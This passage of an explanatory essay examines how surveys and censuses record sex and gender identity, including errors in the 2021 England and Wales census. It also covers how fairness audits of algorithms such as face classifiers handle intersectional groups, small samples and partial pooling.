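These can differ for the same person, and each can be complicated. Kennedy, Khanna and colleagues point out in *He, she, they* (2025) that sex covers chromosomes, gene expression, hormones and anatomy. Legal sex can depend on which law applies. In the UK, adults can apply for a Gender Recognition Certificate, which changes their legally recognised sex, including on their birth certificate. But in April 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that "sex" in the Equality Act, the main law against discrimination, means biological sex regardless of any certificate. A transgender woman with a certificate is therefore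 legally female for some purposes but not under the Equality Act.

The same question can measure different things if its instructions differ. The most recent censuses in all parts of the UK asked "What is your sex?" and offered "Female" and "Male", but the Government Statistical Service's *Sex harmonisation guidance* (2019) notes that the instructions varied between nations. In England and Wales, the online instructions originally let people go by their passport. The campaign group Fair Play for Women went to court, arguing that this allowed people to self-identify their sex "through the back door". Less than two weeks before census day, a judge ordered that the instructions be changed to allow only a birth certificate or Gender Recognition Certificate, Research Live (2021) reported. Scotland let people answer according to their gender identity, which the campaign group For Women Scotland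 objects to in *Scotland's Census 2031*. A transgender woman without a Gender Recognition Certificate should therefore have ticked "Male" in Cardiff but could tick "Female" in Edinburgh.

The inconsistency extends beyond the census. The Government Statistical Service's *Developing sex and gender identity harmonised standards* (2026) reviewed 101 British surveys. It found 71 questions on sex that offered only "female" and "male", six that offered similar pairs such as "men" and "women", and 13 with further options such as "intersex", "non-binary" or "other". If "transgender" is added to such a list, a transgender woman must choose between two answers that are both true.

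Separate fields avoid this. A data model from the Welsh Government (2025) requires exactly one value for sex at birth, and allows at most one legal sex and any number of gender identities. It also has optional fields for pronouns and "administrative gender".

### Disparities that disappear into two groups

A male/female comparison can't show how transgender people fare, because it spreads them across both groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.5% of patients are transgender and 40% of them avoid seeing a doctor, compared with 10% of other patients. If the form records half of the transgender patients as male and half as female, and the two groups are the same size, the rate is 10.15% in each. The table shows no gap, although transgender patients are four times as likely as other patients to avoid care.

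Surveys that ask about gender identity suggest that hardship is common among transgender people. Of the more than 92,000 respondents to the 2022 US Transgender Survey, 24% said that fear of mistreatment had kept them from seeing a doctor when they needed one in the previous year. About 34% were living in poverty, and 18% were unemployed. The respondents were volunteers, so these rates may not hold for all transgender Americans, and the survey had no comparison group. To measure a disparity properly, a survey needs a random sample of the whole population and a question that identifies transgender respondents.

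NHS-R Community's *Sex/Gender*, written by English health-service analysts, reports that identifying transgender patients in health records has been "largely impossible", even though they often face additional health problems and differences in care.

### Software with two possible answers

Some face-analysis software labels people male or female from a photograph, without asking them. In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Os Keyes reviewed 58 research papers on this technology. About 95% treated gender as binary, 72% as unchangeable and 60% as physiological.

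In *How Computers See Gender* (2019), Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker tested commercial gender classifiers from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft on 2,450 Instagram photographs whose owners had labelled their own gender with a hashtag. Among people who had not labelled themselves transgender, the services were right on average for 98.3% of women and 97.6% of men. The services labelled transgender men as women up to 38% of the time, and were wrong about every person who identified as agender, genderqueer or non-binary.

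People who describe themselves as transgender in a public hashtag may look different from those who do not, so the error rates for transgender men and women might not apply more widely. But software that can only output "male" or "female" will misclassify non-binary people in any set of photographs, however much training data it has.

Some vendors have since withdrawn the feature. Google removed gender labels from its image-labelling service in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire gender prediction from its face-analysis service. Amazon instead warned customers in its documentation that the label describes appearance and should not be used to determine gender identity. Removing the label prevents mislabelling, but face-matching software could still work less well for transgender people. An audit that divides its volunteers only into male and female, as the British police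 test did, cannot show whether it does.

### Asking two questions instead of one

A common alternative is the two-step question, which asks for a person's sex at birth and then their current gender. The analyst counts people as transgender or non-binary if the two answers differ. Respondents don't have to know the word "transgender" or apply it to themselves, and the data still include everyone's sex at birth.

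Canada's 2021 census asked about both sex and gender, and 0.33% of people gave a gender that differed from their sex, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of statistics on gender identity*. Estimates from American studies range from 0.3% to 0.6%. The Canadian result is plausible because it falls within that range, but the range is too wide to be a strong check on its accuracy.

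The method's main weakness is that a mistake on either question can make someone appear transgender. Suppose that 0.4% of people are transgender, and that one person in a thousand ticks the wrong box on each question. About 0.2% of the population would then be wrongly recorded as transgender, a third of the 0.6% recorded in total. Small error rates often distort counts of rare groups in this way. An online form can catch many of these mistakes by asking people to confirm their answers when the two differ.

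Countries ask about gender in different ways. The Government Statistical Service found ten recent censuses that collected gender identity or something similar. Seven used a separate question, and three added options to the question on sex. Most of the seven asked about gender directly after sex, but New Zealand asked about gender first. Australia asked about gender identity for the first time in August 2026. People aged 16 and over could choose man, woman, non-binary or another term, or decline to answer (Mcguirk, 2026, *Australia adds optional gender identity and sexual orientation questions to census*).

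### The 2021 census of England and Wales

The 2021 census of England and Wales kept its two-option question on sex and added a voluntary one for people aged 16 and over: "Is the gender you identify with the same as your sex registered at birth?" Those who ticked "No" could write in their gender identity. The Office for National Statistics, which runs the census, recorded 262,112 people who answered "No", or 0.54% of the population aged 16 and over. Of these, 117,775 gave no specific identity that the office could code.

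The Oxford sociologist Michael Biggs noticed that people whose main language was not English (or Welsh, in Wales) made up 10% of the population but 29% of those the census recorded as transgender. Newham, in east London, had the highest proportion of people recorded as transgender, at 1.51%, according to BBC News' *Census may have overestimated number of trans people in England and Wales*. English was not the main language of 35% of its residents. Biggs argued in April 2023 that some people had misunderstood the question.

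This is likely because respondents had to understand "the gender you identify with" and "sex registered at birth" and compare them. Also, anyone who answered "No" because they thought the question did not apply to them was counted as transgender.

Scotland's 2022 census asked "Do you consider yourself to be trans, or have a trans history?" Someone who answered "No" without understanding the question was recorded as not transgender. The results, published in June 2024, allow a comparison, calculated here from the census counts for people aged 16 and over.

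| Group | Recorded as transgender, England and Wales | Recorded as transgender, Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| Main language is English (or Welsh, in Wales) | 0.42% | 0.43% |
| Other main language, speaks English well or very well | 1.48% | 0.65% |
| Other main language, speaks English poorly or not at all | 2.24% | 0.47% |
| Everyone | 0.54% | 0.44% |

The England and Wales census and the Scottish census recorded closely matching proportions of transgender people among those whose main language is English, but the proportions diverged for everyone else. In England and Wales, the proportion rose as English proficiency fell, but in Scotland it did not. This is strong evidence that the wording used in England and Wales caused errors, but it isn't conclusive, because the two questions measure slightly different things and migrants in London may differ from migrants in Glasgow.

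### How large was the error?

The Scottish figures allow a rough estimate of the error. If people in England and Wales whose main language was not English had been recorded as transgender at the same rates as their Scottish counterparts, about 28,500 of them would have been recorded as transgender instead of 76,330. The difference of roughly 48,000 is 18% of everyone recorded as transgender. Subtracting it would lower the proportion for England and Wales to 0.44%, the same as in Scotland. Among people who spoke English poorly or not at all, about four in five transgender records would be errors.

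The national total could still be close to the truth, because 2.9 million people skipped the question. If about 1.6% of them were transgender, they would offset the extra 48,000. That is several times the rate among people who answered, but people may well be more likely to skip a question when the answer is sensitive. This is why the Office for National Statistics said in November 2023 that it could not tell whether its figure was too high or too low.

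Errors in who is counted as transgender can cancel out in the total but still distort comparisons between groups. In England and Wales, the census recorded that 8.3% of transgender people spoke English poorly or not at all, compared with 1.8% of people who said their gender matched their sex. In Scotland, the figures were 1.2% and 1.1%. An official who relied on the figures for England and Wales might have concluded that services for transgender people urgently needed interpreters. The same errors could distort comparisons of any other characteristic associated with poor English, such as being born abroad.

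The Office for National Statistics suggested checking results against those for people who had written in an identity, since they were less likely to have ticked the wrong box. This check helps, but it discards many correct answers. Even among people whose main language was English, 37% of those recorded as transgender had no written answer that could be coded. The check may also miss some errors. Among people with poor or no English, 0.65% were recorded as transgender with a specific identity, about twice the Scottish rate.

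### How the figures lost their accredited status

The office at first defended its estimates by comparing them with the GP Patient Survey, a large survey of patients in England. But that survey's question had very similar wording, so agreement between the two was poor evidence that the estimates were accurate.

After the Scottish release, the office asked the regulator to remove the figures' status as accredited official statistics, and in September 2024 the regulator reclassified them as "official statistics in development". The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of statistics on gender identity* (2024) criticised the office for being defensive and explaining the uncertainty poorly, but found no evidence that interest groups had captured it, as some critics had claimed. It also acknowledged that neither organisation had spotted the risk while the office was developing the question.

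Both organisations distinguish the national total from more detailed figures. In the Office for National Statistics' *Better understanding the strengths and limitations of gender identity statistics*, the deputy national statistician described the national figure as broadly consistent with Scotland's census and other sources. The Office for Statistics Regulation considered the national figure of "1 in 200" unlikely to seriously mislead anyone, but would not say the same of some local figures. The practical harm seems to have been limited, since the regulator found no policy decision that directly cited the data.

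The Government Statistical Service withdrew the question as a recommended standard in December 2024 and expects to complete a new one in spring 2027. For the 2031 census, the Office for National Statistics called sex "essential" in *Census 2031* (2025) but said it needed more information about gender identity. It noted that some people do not accept gender identity as a valid concept. The office received 722 responses to its consultation and said in April 2026 that it would publish its conclusions later that year (Office for National Statistics, 2026). A Daily Mail article quoted on Mumsnet (2026) reported that the 2027 trial census of 220,000 households will not ask about gender identity.

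In October 2026 the Government Statistical Service (2024) published a standard for sex, with separate questions on sex at birth and sex as modified by a Gender Recognition Certificate. It developed the questions quickly because departments wanted guidance after the Supreme Court's ruling. To save time, it left several small groups out of the tests, including people with poor English. It plans to test the questions on these groups before updating the standard in summer 2027, but until then departments could be repeating the mistake of 2021.

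### Weighting a three-option survey to a two-option census

A survey with a good gender question still depends on the census. Women, for instance, have traditionally been more likely than men to answer surveys, so analysts give each respondent a weight:

weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the sample

If women are 52% of the population but 56% of the sample, each woman's response gets a weight of 52 ÷ 56, or about 0.93. Researchers can't calculate a weight for non-binary respondents this way if the census doesn't count them as a group, because nobody knows their share of the population. Kennedy and colleagues compare several solutions.

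| Method | What the analyst does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Assign a sex to respondents | Predicts whether each non-binary person would have ticked "male" or "female" in the census | Gives people an answer that they chose not to give |
| Combine non-binary people with women | Assumes that they are treated more like women than like men | Confuses sex and gender further |
| Remove non-binary people | Calculates results from men and women only | Wastes their answers and leaves them out of the results |
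| Estimate gender in the population | Splits the census totals for males and females into men, women and non-binary people | Needs a population share that may be wrong |

The researchers tried the last two methods on the Poverty Tracker, a survey of adults in New York City. In 2020 it asked people whether they identified as male, female or "something else". There were 833 female and 652 male respondents, and seven who chose another gender. The estimated poverty rate was 23.65% when the researchers removed those seven people, and 23.55% when they kept them and assumed that 0.5% of the population was non-binary. Both estimates had a standard error of 1.72 points. The paper's text and table give different figures for severe hardship, but in both, the two methods differ by at most about 0.3 points.

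This shows that the choice has little effect on a citywide rate, which is almost inevitable because the group is so small. Even if 60% of non-binary New Yorkers were poor, leaving out 0.5% of the population would lower the overall rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. The result doesn't show whether non-binary people are poorer than others. The researchers did not publish a separate rate for the seven respondents, partly to protect their privacy. An estimate from seven people would be imprecise, with a standard error of 16 percentage points if the true rate were 25%.

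Because the methods were almost equally accurate, Kennedy and colleagues chose between them on ethical grounds. They kept non-binary people in the data, partly so that later analysts could combine several groups of respondents and estimate a separate rate for them. With seven non-binary people in each group, reaching 100 would take about 14 groups. The method is also partly circular because the researchers took the 0.5% from the sample itself, so the weights could not correct for non-binary people being more or less likely to take part. They did check the figure against limited local data, which suggested that it was reasonable.

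A census with a reliable gender question would solve this problem. The Market Research Society (2026), which represents British market researchers, similarly told the Office for National Statistics that its members rely on gender identity data, among other things, to make their samples representative.

### Sex, gender identity or both?

The most prominent British case against recording gender identity instead of sex is a 2025 review that the sociologist Alice Sullivan led for the UK Government. It argues that sex affects many parts of people's lives, and that organisations which stop recording it, or combine it with gender identity, can no longer measure those effects.

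The error from recording gender identity in place of sex depends on the outcome being measured. In Scotland, about 20,000 people aged 16 and over said they were transgender or had a trans history. Even if all of them had answered the sex question according to their gender identity, this would have changed fewer than one answer in 200, so For Women Scotland exaggerates when it says the census "destroyed the integrity" of data on sex. But the effect can be large where one sex is rare. Suppose that courts convict 1,000 males and 20 females of an offence. If five of those males identify as women and the courts record gender identity, the recorded number of women rises by 25%, while the number of men falls by only 0.5%, which would seriously mislead a researcher studying female offenders.

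The argument against recording only sex is that the male and female averages can hide even a severe disadvantage for transgender people, as in the example of patients who avoid seeing a doctor. A sex-only record can also group people in a way that doesn't match how a disparity arises. Since May 2026, British government guidance has said that employers must use biological sex when they report their gender pay gap, according to *Gender pay gap reporting* (Meyer and Larter, 2026). A transgender woman whose colleagues all regard her as a woman therefore counts as a man, even if her employer underpays her for the same reasons it underpays other women.

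The two sides are closer on data collection than the dispute suggests. Sullivan's review recommends recording both sex and transgender identity, and argues that combining them also fails transgender people, because nobody can then track how they fare as a group. With both answers, an analyst can compare females with males, transgender people with others, or transgender women with transgender men, without deciding in advance which comparison matters most. For measurement, asking both questions answers both objections better than asking either alone.

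Asking both questions reveals who is transgender, which may put those people at risk if an employer or a hacker sees the record. The Government Statistical Service found that some people with a Gender Recognition Certificate no longer call themselves transgender. They may answer "no" to a question like Scotland's, and may not want to state their sex at birth. If people who fear exposure leave the questions blank or answer them differently, the data will miss some of those most likely to face discrimination.

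People with variations of sex characteristics, sometimes called intersex, are not transgender unless they also identify that way, so they need separate consideration. Scotland's census changed its coding after complaints that it had counted "intersex" as a trans status. A question about these variations could easily lead more people to report one by mistake than correctly.

Even with two good questions, an organisation must also decide which answer to use in a published table headed "women". The relevant fact for cervical screening is whether a person has a cervix, which neither question records directly, while for harassment by strangers it is how the person looks to others. An organisation that collects both answers can report results by each and show whether the choice changes the gap, provided it has enough transgender respondents to distinguish a real difference from chance.

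## What do all-combinations groups find, and what do they miss?

Even with good questions about race and gender, analysts can miss a disparity if they compare races and genders only separately. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) showed how this happened in American employment law and used the term intersectionality for the way racism and sexism combine in Black women's lives.

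### Black women in court

In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women challenged General Motors' seniority system. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and in a later recession it laid off the newest workers first. Every Black woman hired after 1970 lost her job. The court saw no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964, even though those women were White. It dismissed the race claim and suggested combining it with another race case against the company. It would not let the women claim discrimination as Black women, and warned against creating new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

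In *Moore v Hughes Helicopters*, the court would not let a Black woman represent all women at the company, because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. That left her with statistics on Black women only. Between 1976 and 1979 they held at most 2.2% of first-level supervisory jobs, while White men held at least 70%. But promoting just two Black women would have brought their number up to the expected level, so the court did not accept the figures as evidence of discrimination. In *Payne v Travenol*, the court also refused to let two Black women represent all the Black employees at a factory. Courts reasoned in such cases that Black women's interests conflicted with Black men's.

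A court could therefore find a Black woman too unlike other women, or other Black workers, to use their statistics, and also find that there were too few Black women to prove a pattern. Crenshaw notes that some courts accepted combined claims. White men who allege reverse discrimination also combine race and sex, yet Crenshaw found no court that had rejected their claims for doing so.

### How two gaps of zero can hide a large one

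A simple example from Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, shows the statistical side of the problem. A system accepts every Black man and every White woman, and rejects everyone else. With 100 people in each group, the results are:

| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
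| Both races together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A system can reject every Black woman and still show no gap between races or between genders. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, but it can also happen without anyone intending it.

The missing information is whether the gender gap differs by race:

interaction = (Black women's rate − Black men's rate) − (White women's rate − White men's rate)

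In the example, the interaction is (0 − 100) − (100 − 0) = −200 percentage points. An interaction of zero would mean the gender gap was the same for both races. When the four groups are the same size, an analyst can't determine the interaction from the overall race and gender gaps and has to look at all four groups.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known audit of this kind. It tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled faces as male or female. The companies have long since replaced the versions tested in 2017, so the error rates are out of date, but the design is still a model for audits.

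The researchers collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. These are the percentages of faces that each service labelled incorrectly:

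| | Everyone | All women | All darker-skinned people | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 10.7 | 12.9 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 21.3 | 16.5 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 20.3 | 22.4 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The paper defines these rates as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make them the share of people given each label who were labelled wrongly. But its other results are consistent with these rates only if they are the share of people in each group whom the software mislabelled. For example, 20.8% of about 270 darker women is 56 people, or 70% of Microsoft's 80 errors. That falls within the paper's reported range of 61% to 72% for darker women's share of each service's errors.

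Comparing women with men, or darker with lighter people, was enough to reveal a problem here, unlike in the invented example. Splitting people into four groups showed more precisely where it was. Face++ seemed to work worse for darker-skinned people, but it mislabelled fewer than 1% of darker men, about the same as lighter men. With at least 270 people in each group, the gaps for darker women were too large to be sampling error.

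Darker women's error rate can be higher or lower than the separate effects of skin tone and gender would predict, depending on whether error rates are compared as differences or ratios. For IBM, the gender gap was 22.7 percentage points among darker people and 6.8 among lighter people, an interaction of 15.9 points. The pattern reverses with ratios. Darker women's error rate was about three times darker men's, while lighter women's was more than twenty times lighter men's, because lighter men's was so close to zero. Claims that two disadvantages add up or multiply therefore need to specify the scale.

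African parliaments' photographs were generally lower in quality than European ones, which could have made darker faces harder to classify. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the South African photographs, whose quality was more consistent. Microsoft's classifier mislabelled 23.8% of the darker women in them and nobody else. Image quality therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gap, although the sample included only about 27 lighter women, too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent for that group.

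The audit used only two genders because the software did. The researchers assigned each person's gender based on name, title and appearance, and acknowledged that two labels cannot properly represent transgender people.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018, after the companies had updated their software. The error rate for darker women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not tested, mislabelled 31.4% and 22.5% of darker women. Public criticism probably encouraged the three companies to improve, but the second audit used the same photographs, so the improvement may have been smaller on other images. The disparity persists in some face software, since the British police test of 2025 also found far more false matches for Black women than for Black men.

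### Comparing the best and worst groups

Gender Shades had only four groups, so a reader could compare them by eye. With more attributes, analysts need a rule for forming groups and a number to summarise the differences. The usual rule is the all-combinations partition, also called a Cartesian partition, which crosses every value of every attribute:

number of groups = values of attribute 1 × values of attribute 2 × ...

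Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, summarise the result with one ratio:

worst-case ratio = lowest rate in any group ÷ highest rate in any group

A ratio of 1 means every group has the same rate. The measure extends the four-fifths rule, an American guideline that treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as a warning of discrimination. If the true worst-case ratio for selection is at least 0.8, every pair of combined groups satisfies the rule. The same holds for any broader groups made from them, because a broader group's rate is an average of the rates inside it and must fall within their range. This guarantee does not extend to groups defined by attributes the analyst left out.

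The researchers applied the ratio to a model that predicts whether law graduates pass the bar exam. These are the percentages of successful candidates whom the model wrongly predicted would fail:

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.2 | 3.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Men | 2.0 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

With only two race categories, the rates were 2.6% for non-White candidates and 1.0% for White candidates, a ratio of about 0.4. The worst-case ratio across all eight groups is 0.04. Much of that drop comes from separating Black candidates from other non-White candidates. The non-White category had also included Asian women, who had the lowest rate of the eight groups. Women had a lower rate than men in every race, so the table is a better argument for detailed race categories than for interactions between race and gender.

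The ratio also depends heavily on whether the analyst counts correct predictions or errors. The model wrongly predicted failure for 6.5% of successful Black men and correctly predicted success for the other 93.5%, compared with 99.8% of successful Asian women. The worst-case ratio for correct predictions is 0.94, which easily passes the four-fifths test, but the ratio for errors in the same set of predictions is 0.04. When errors are rare, one group with almost none can push the ratio close to zero, and a small group may have none by chance. Ghosh and colleagues suggest adding measures of statistical significance for small groups.

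### Searching thousands of groups

Kearns and colleagues instead search a large family of groups for the one that a system treats most unfairly. The family might include every group that an auditor can describe by combining attributes, such as "Black women" or "disabled men over 65". It has to be limited, because only a system that never makes a mistake could be fair to every possible group. Any other system is unfair to the group made up of the people it was wrong about.

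To search for unfairly treated groups, the auditor tries to predict the system's decisions from the protected attributes alone. In the example with Black men and White women, race and gender together predict every decision perfectly, although neither helps on its own. If the auditor can find a rule that predicts well enough, the rule identifies an unfairly treated group. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing and prediction are equally hard here, so under standard assumptions no fast method can solve every case. Ordinary machine-learning methods often work well in practice, but an unfairly treated group may still exist when they find nothing.

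They also use the search to train fairer systems. One algorithm proposes a classifier, another looks for the group that classifier treats worst, and the first adjusts its proposal in response. With an ideal search method, the resulting system is nearly as accurate as any that satisfies the fairness limit. It chooses at random among several classifiers.

The limit applies to the size-weighted gap that Himmelreich and colleagues criticise:

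group's share of the population × difference between its rate and the overall rate ≤ limit

When the system is judged by false positives, the share counts only group members who do not have the condition. For selection rates in the four-group example, Black women are a quarter of the population and their rate is 50 points below average, so their weighted gap is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The same limit allows much larger gaps for smaller groups. With a limit of 0.01, these are the largest gaps that would pass:

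| Group's share of the population | Largest gap allowed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5 points |
| 5% | 20 points |
| 2% | 50 points |
| 1% or less | Any gap |

Eighteen yes-or-no attributes have 262,144 combinations, and estimating an ordinary rate for each would require an enormous sample. The weighting lets an auditor use a far smaller sample, because a large error in a tiny group's rate hardly affects its weighted gap. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows an auditor to ignore small groups. A passing result is therefore good evidence about large groups but very little evidence about small ones, even when the population is large enough to measure a small group's rate accurately.

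The method is most useful for finding large groups that nobody thought to check. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 follow-up found that common fairness algorithms often equalised results for single attributes but left substantial gaps between combined groups. That suggests gerrymandering is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. However, the groups the method finds can be hard to interpret. In the original experiment, on American crime data, a group was everyone whose weighted sum of 18 attributes exceeded some value. Such a group may have no name, and its members may have nothing in common that explains why the system treats them badly.

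### How quickly groups run out of people

The court that worried about "permutation and combination" was right that combining categories quickly multiplies the number of groups. Crossing the seven race categories in the 2024 federal standard with three genders, five age bands and two disability statuses produces 7 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 210 groups. In a sample of 2,000 people, that leaves fewer than ten people per group on average. Adding a question with four possible answers would raise the number of groups to 840 and lower the average to between two and three people.

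This assumes that each person has only one race. The federal form lets people tick one or more of seven boxes, which allows 127 possible answers. Keeping every combination separate would produce 127 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 3,810 groups. Most analysts avoid this by putting everyone who ticks more than one box into a single group. Hoogstra, Slyman and Sandstede (2025), in *Quantitative metrics for trait and identity distributions*, did this for contestants on the American television show *Survivor*. They crossed five age bands, three genders and six racial groups, which made 90 combinations for 697 contestants, an average of about eight people each. They put the nine contestants with more than one recorded race into a "multiracial" group, and acknowledged that exclusive categories make it harder to represent people's identities faithfully.

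The average also hides how small some groups are. Suppose that 1% of people belong to one racial group, 0.5% are non-binary, 20% are in one age band and 20% are disabled, and that these attributes are unrelated. Two people in a million would then belong to all four groups. A random sample would need 50 million people to include about 100 of them, so no ordinary survey could measure a disparity for this group directly.

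Extreme results are more likely to occur by chance when groups are smaller and more numerous, so a worst-case ratio across 210 groups would usually look alarming even if the system treated them all alike. If the groups were equal in size, each would contain less than 0.5% of the population, so none could exceed a size-weighted limit of 0.01. The same sample could therefore fail the worst-case audit by chance and pass the size-weighted one despite severe unfairness. A search across larger groups might still detect a problem that affected, for instance, disabled Black women of every age.

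### Borrowing information from similar groups

Partial pooling is a compromise between merging small groups and trusting each group's own result. An analyst first estimates what a group's attributes would predict if their effects simply added up:

group's rate = overall rate + race effect + gender effect + age effect + disability effect + group's own departure

The departure is whatever the separate effects do not explain. For each group, the analyst then combines the observed rate with the prediction:

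pooled estimate = w × observed rate + (1 − w) × predicted rate

w = variance of the departures ÷ (variance of the departures + squared standard error)

The weight *w* is close to 1 for a large group and close to 0 for a small one. Models that weight groups this way are called multilevel models because they describe both individuals and groups. Health researchers often use a version called multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA).

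In MAIHDA, the analyst first fits a model without the individual attributes and calculates how much of the total variation lies between the combined groups. If that is 4%, knowing someone's group does little to predict that person's health, even if the groups' averages differ. The analyst then adds the attributes to the model. If the variation between groups falls by 90%, most of the differences between groups come from the attributes' separate effects added together, and interactions explain little. People with several disadvantages can still be much worse off in that case, because the effects of each disadvantage add up.

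Partial pooling reduces false alarms. In an invented example, a survey asks workers whether their employer treats them badly. The predicted rate for a group of ten people is 30%, but six say yes. If groups' true rates differ from their predicted rates with a standard deviation of 5 points, the variance is 25. The squared standard error for ten people is about 210, so the observed rate gets a weight *w* of 25 ÷ 235, or 0.11, and the pooled estimate is 33%. With 1,000 people and the same observed rate, it would be 58%. If chance produced most of the difference in the small group, 33% is a better estimate than 60%.

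But it is far too low if 60% is the group's true rate. The error is even larger when only one group truly departs from its prediction, because the model uses the other groups to estimate how large departures usually are. Suppose 209 of the 210 groups match their predictions exactly and one is truly 30 points higher. The variance of the departures is then only about 4, and with ten people in the exceptional group, the pooled estimate would be about 31%. The group would need about 490 members before its own result counted for as much as the prediction. This is a serious drawback for intersectional research, which often looks for this kind of exception.

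An analyst can reduce the risk by publishing the observed rate and group size next to the pooled estimate, and by collecting more data on groups whose observed rates are far from their predictions. Models that allow a few groups to differ greatly from their predictions also smooth exceptions less. Even so, in a group of ten, a real exception can still look identical to bad luck.

### What a survey of AI workers had to merge

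These limits affect research that sets out to study combined groups. In *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace*, Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in AI about their experiences at work and received 796 complete responses. They asked about age, gender, pronouns, sexual orientation, transgender and intersex identity, race and disability. To protect anonymity and make the statistics more reliable, they reported results only for groups of at least 30.

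That rule removed much of the detail in respondents' answers. The researchers merged non-binary, genderfluid, agender and several other identities into one group of 32, and combined Southeast Asian, Native American and Pacific Islander respondents with others in a group of 54. The survey included questions that identified 25 transgender and six intersex respondents, but these groups were too small to analyze separately.

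Abdulsalam and colleagues had to reduce race and gender to two categories each to study them together. They counted White, East Asian and South Asian respondents as the racial majority and everyone else as the racial minority. They counted women and people of other genders as the gender minority. People's experiences seemed to differ by race, especially within the gender minority. These categories cannot show whether Black women had different experiences from Latina women, or whether South Asian women had similar experiences to the White women in their category. The researchers acknowledge that using two categories can hide such differences.

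Even this rough division helped. When the researchers compared races without separating genders, White respondents reported bad experiences about as often as some racial minorities. The researchers attribute this to the large number of women among the White respondents. Women made up 61% of the sample, compared with about 22% of people in the field, and generally reported worse experiences than men.

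The respondents were volunteers, many recruited through organisations for underrepresented groups, so even a much larger survey of this kind might not represent AI workers in general. Partial pooling would have solved only part of the problem, because a pooled estimate for 25 transgender people could still worry respondents who had relied on the promise of anonymity.

### Is a list of groups enough?

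Some critics accept that combined groups can reveal disparities but object to calling the result intersectional fairness. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, argues that this approach focuses on combinations of attributes and neglects how racism and sexism combine to make those attributes matter. When face software works badly for Black women, an audit measures the error rate but doesn't show why the training data contained so few Black women or why technology companies employed so few.

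Kong also objects to treating fairness as nothing more than equal distribution. For example, a police force could buy software with equal error rates for every group and then use it mainly to watch Black neighbourhoods. An audit of error rates would find no disparity, but residents might still reasonably consider the system unfair. Their complaint would be about who the police choose to watch and why, which error rates don't measure.

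*Unfairness in AI* (2022), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, raises another objection, a dilemma about which attributes to include. If fairness requires equality across every combination of attributes, analysts must keep dividing groups by class, sexuality, disability and so on until only individuals remain. If they stop earlier, they have to choose which groups to protect, and disparities can go unnoticed in the combinations they left out.

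This dilemma is real but less damaging than it seems. Analysts always have to stop somewhere, and they can give reasons for their choice, such as evidence of past discrimination or a plausible way for the system to harm a particular group. The researchers who trained fairness algorithms with one, two or more than ten groups of Asian and Pacific Islander people recommend using both subject knowledge and tests on the data to choose training labels, but always checking the results for the most detailed groups available. This is sensible advice, but it can't help with an attribute that nobody recorded.

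Combined groups also have every fault of the categories used to build them. If a form offers only "male" and "female", crossing gender with race creates more groups but none for non-binary people. Each added attribute can also put more people in the wrong group. If each of four attributes is correct for 95% of people and the errors are independent, only about 81% of people are in the right combined group (0.95 to the power of 4).

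Accounts of Gender Shades contain an error of this kind. Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type because they considered racial labels too unstable. But Kong reports their results as error rates for "Black women" and "white men", and Ghosh and colleagues call it an audit of race and gender. Many people with Fitzpatrick type IV skin do not identify as Black, and some people who identify as Black have lighter skin.

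In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) reviewed 30 AI papers that cite scholarship on intersectionality, checking each for six themes, including social power, social context and social justice. Most papers reduced intersectionality to fairness measures for combined groups. Those that discussed power usually meant power within AI development, such as who chooses the data. The exact extent of the pattern is uncertain because the sample came from a single Google Scholar search and only one person may have assessed some of the papers. The review also covers only how researchers use the idea of intersectionality, not whether their measurements are accurate. Ovalle and colleagues say they do not reject fairness for combined groups outright, but want researchers to also study what produces the inequality.

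### Using the groups without taking them for granted

The sociologist Leslie McCall's 2005 distinction between three approaches to categories in intersectional research helps clarify this disagreement. In the anticategorical approach, researchers question the categories themselves because they see people's lives as too complex for fixed groups. In the intracategorical approach, they study people at one neglected intersection, as Crenshaw did with Black women in court. In the intercategorical approach, which includes the all-combinations partition, they provisionally accept existing categories to measure inequality between them.

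These approaches answer different questions, so a study can use more than one. Interviews with transgender AI workers could reveal problems that a survey with 25 of them could not measure. To learn how common those problems are, someone would still have to define a group and count.

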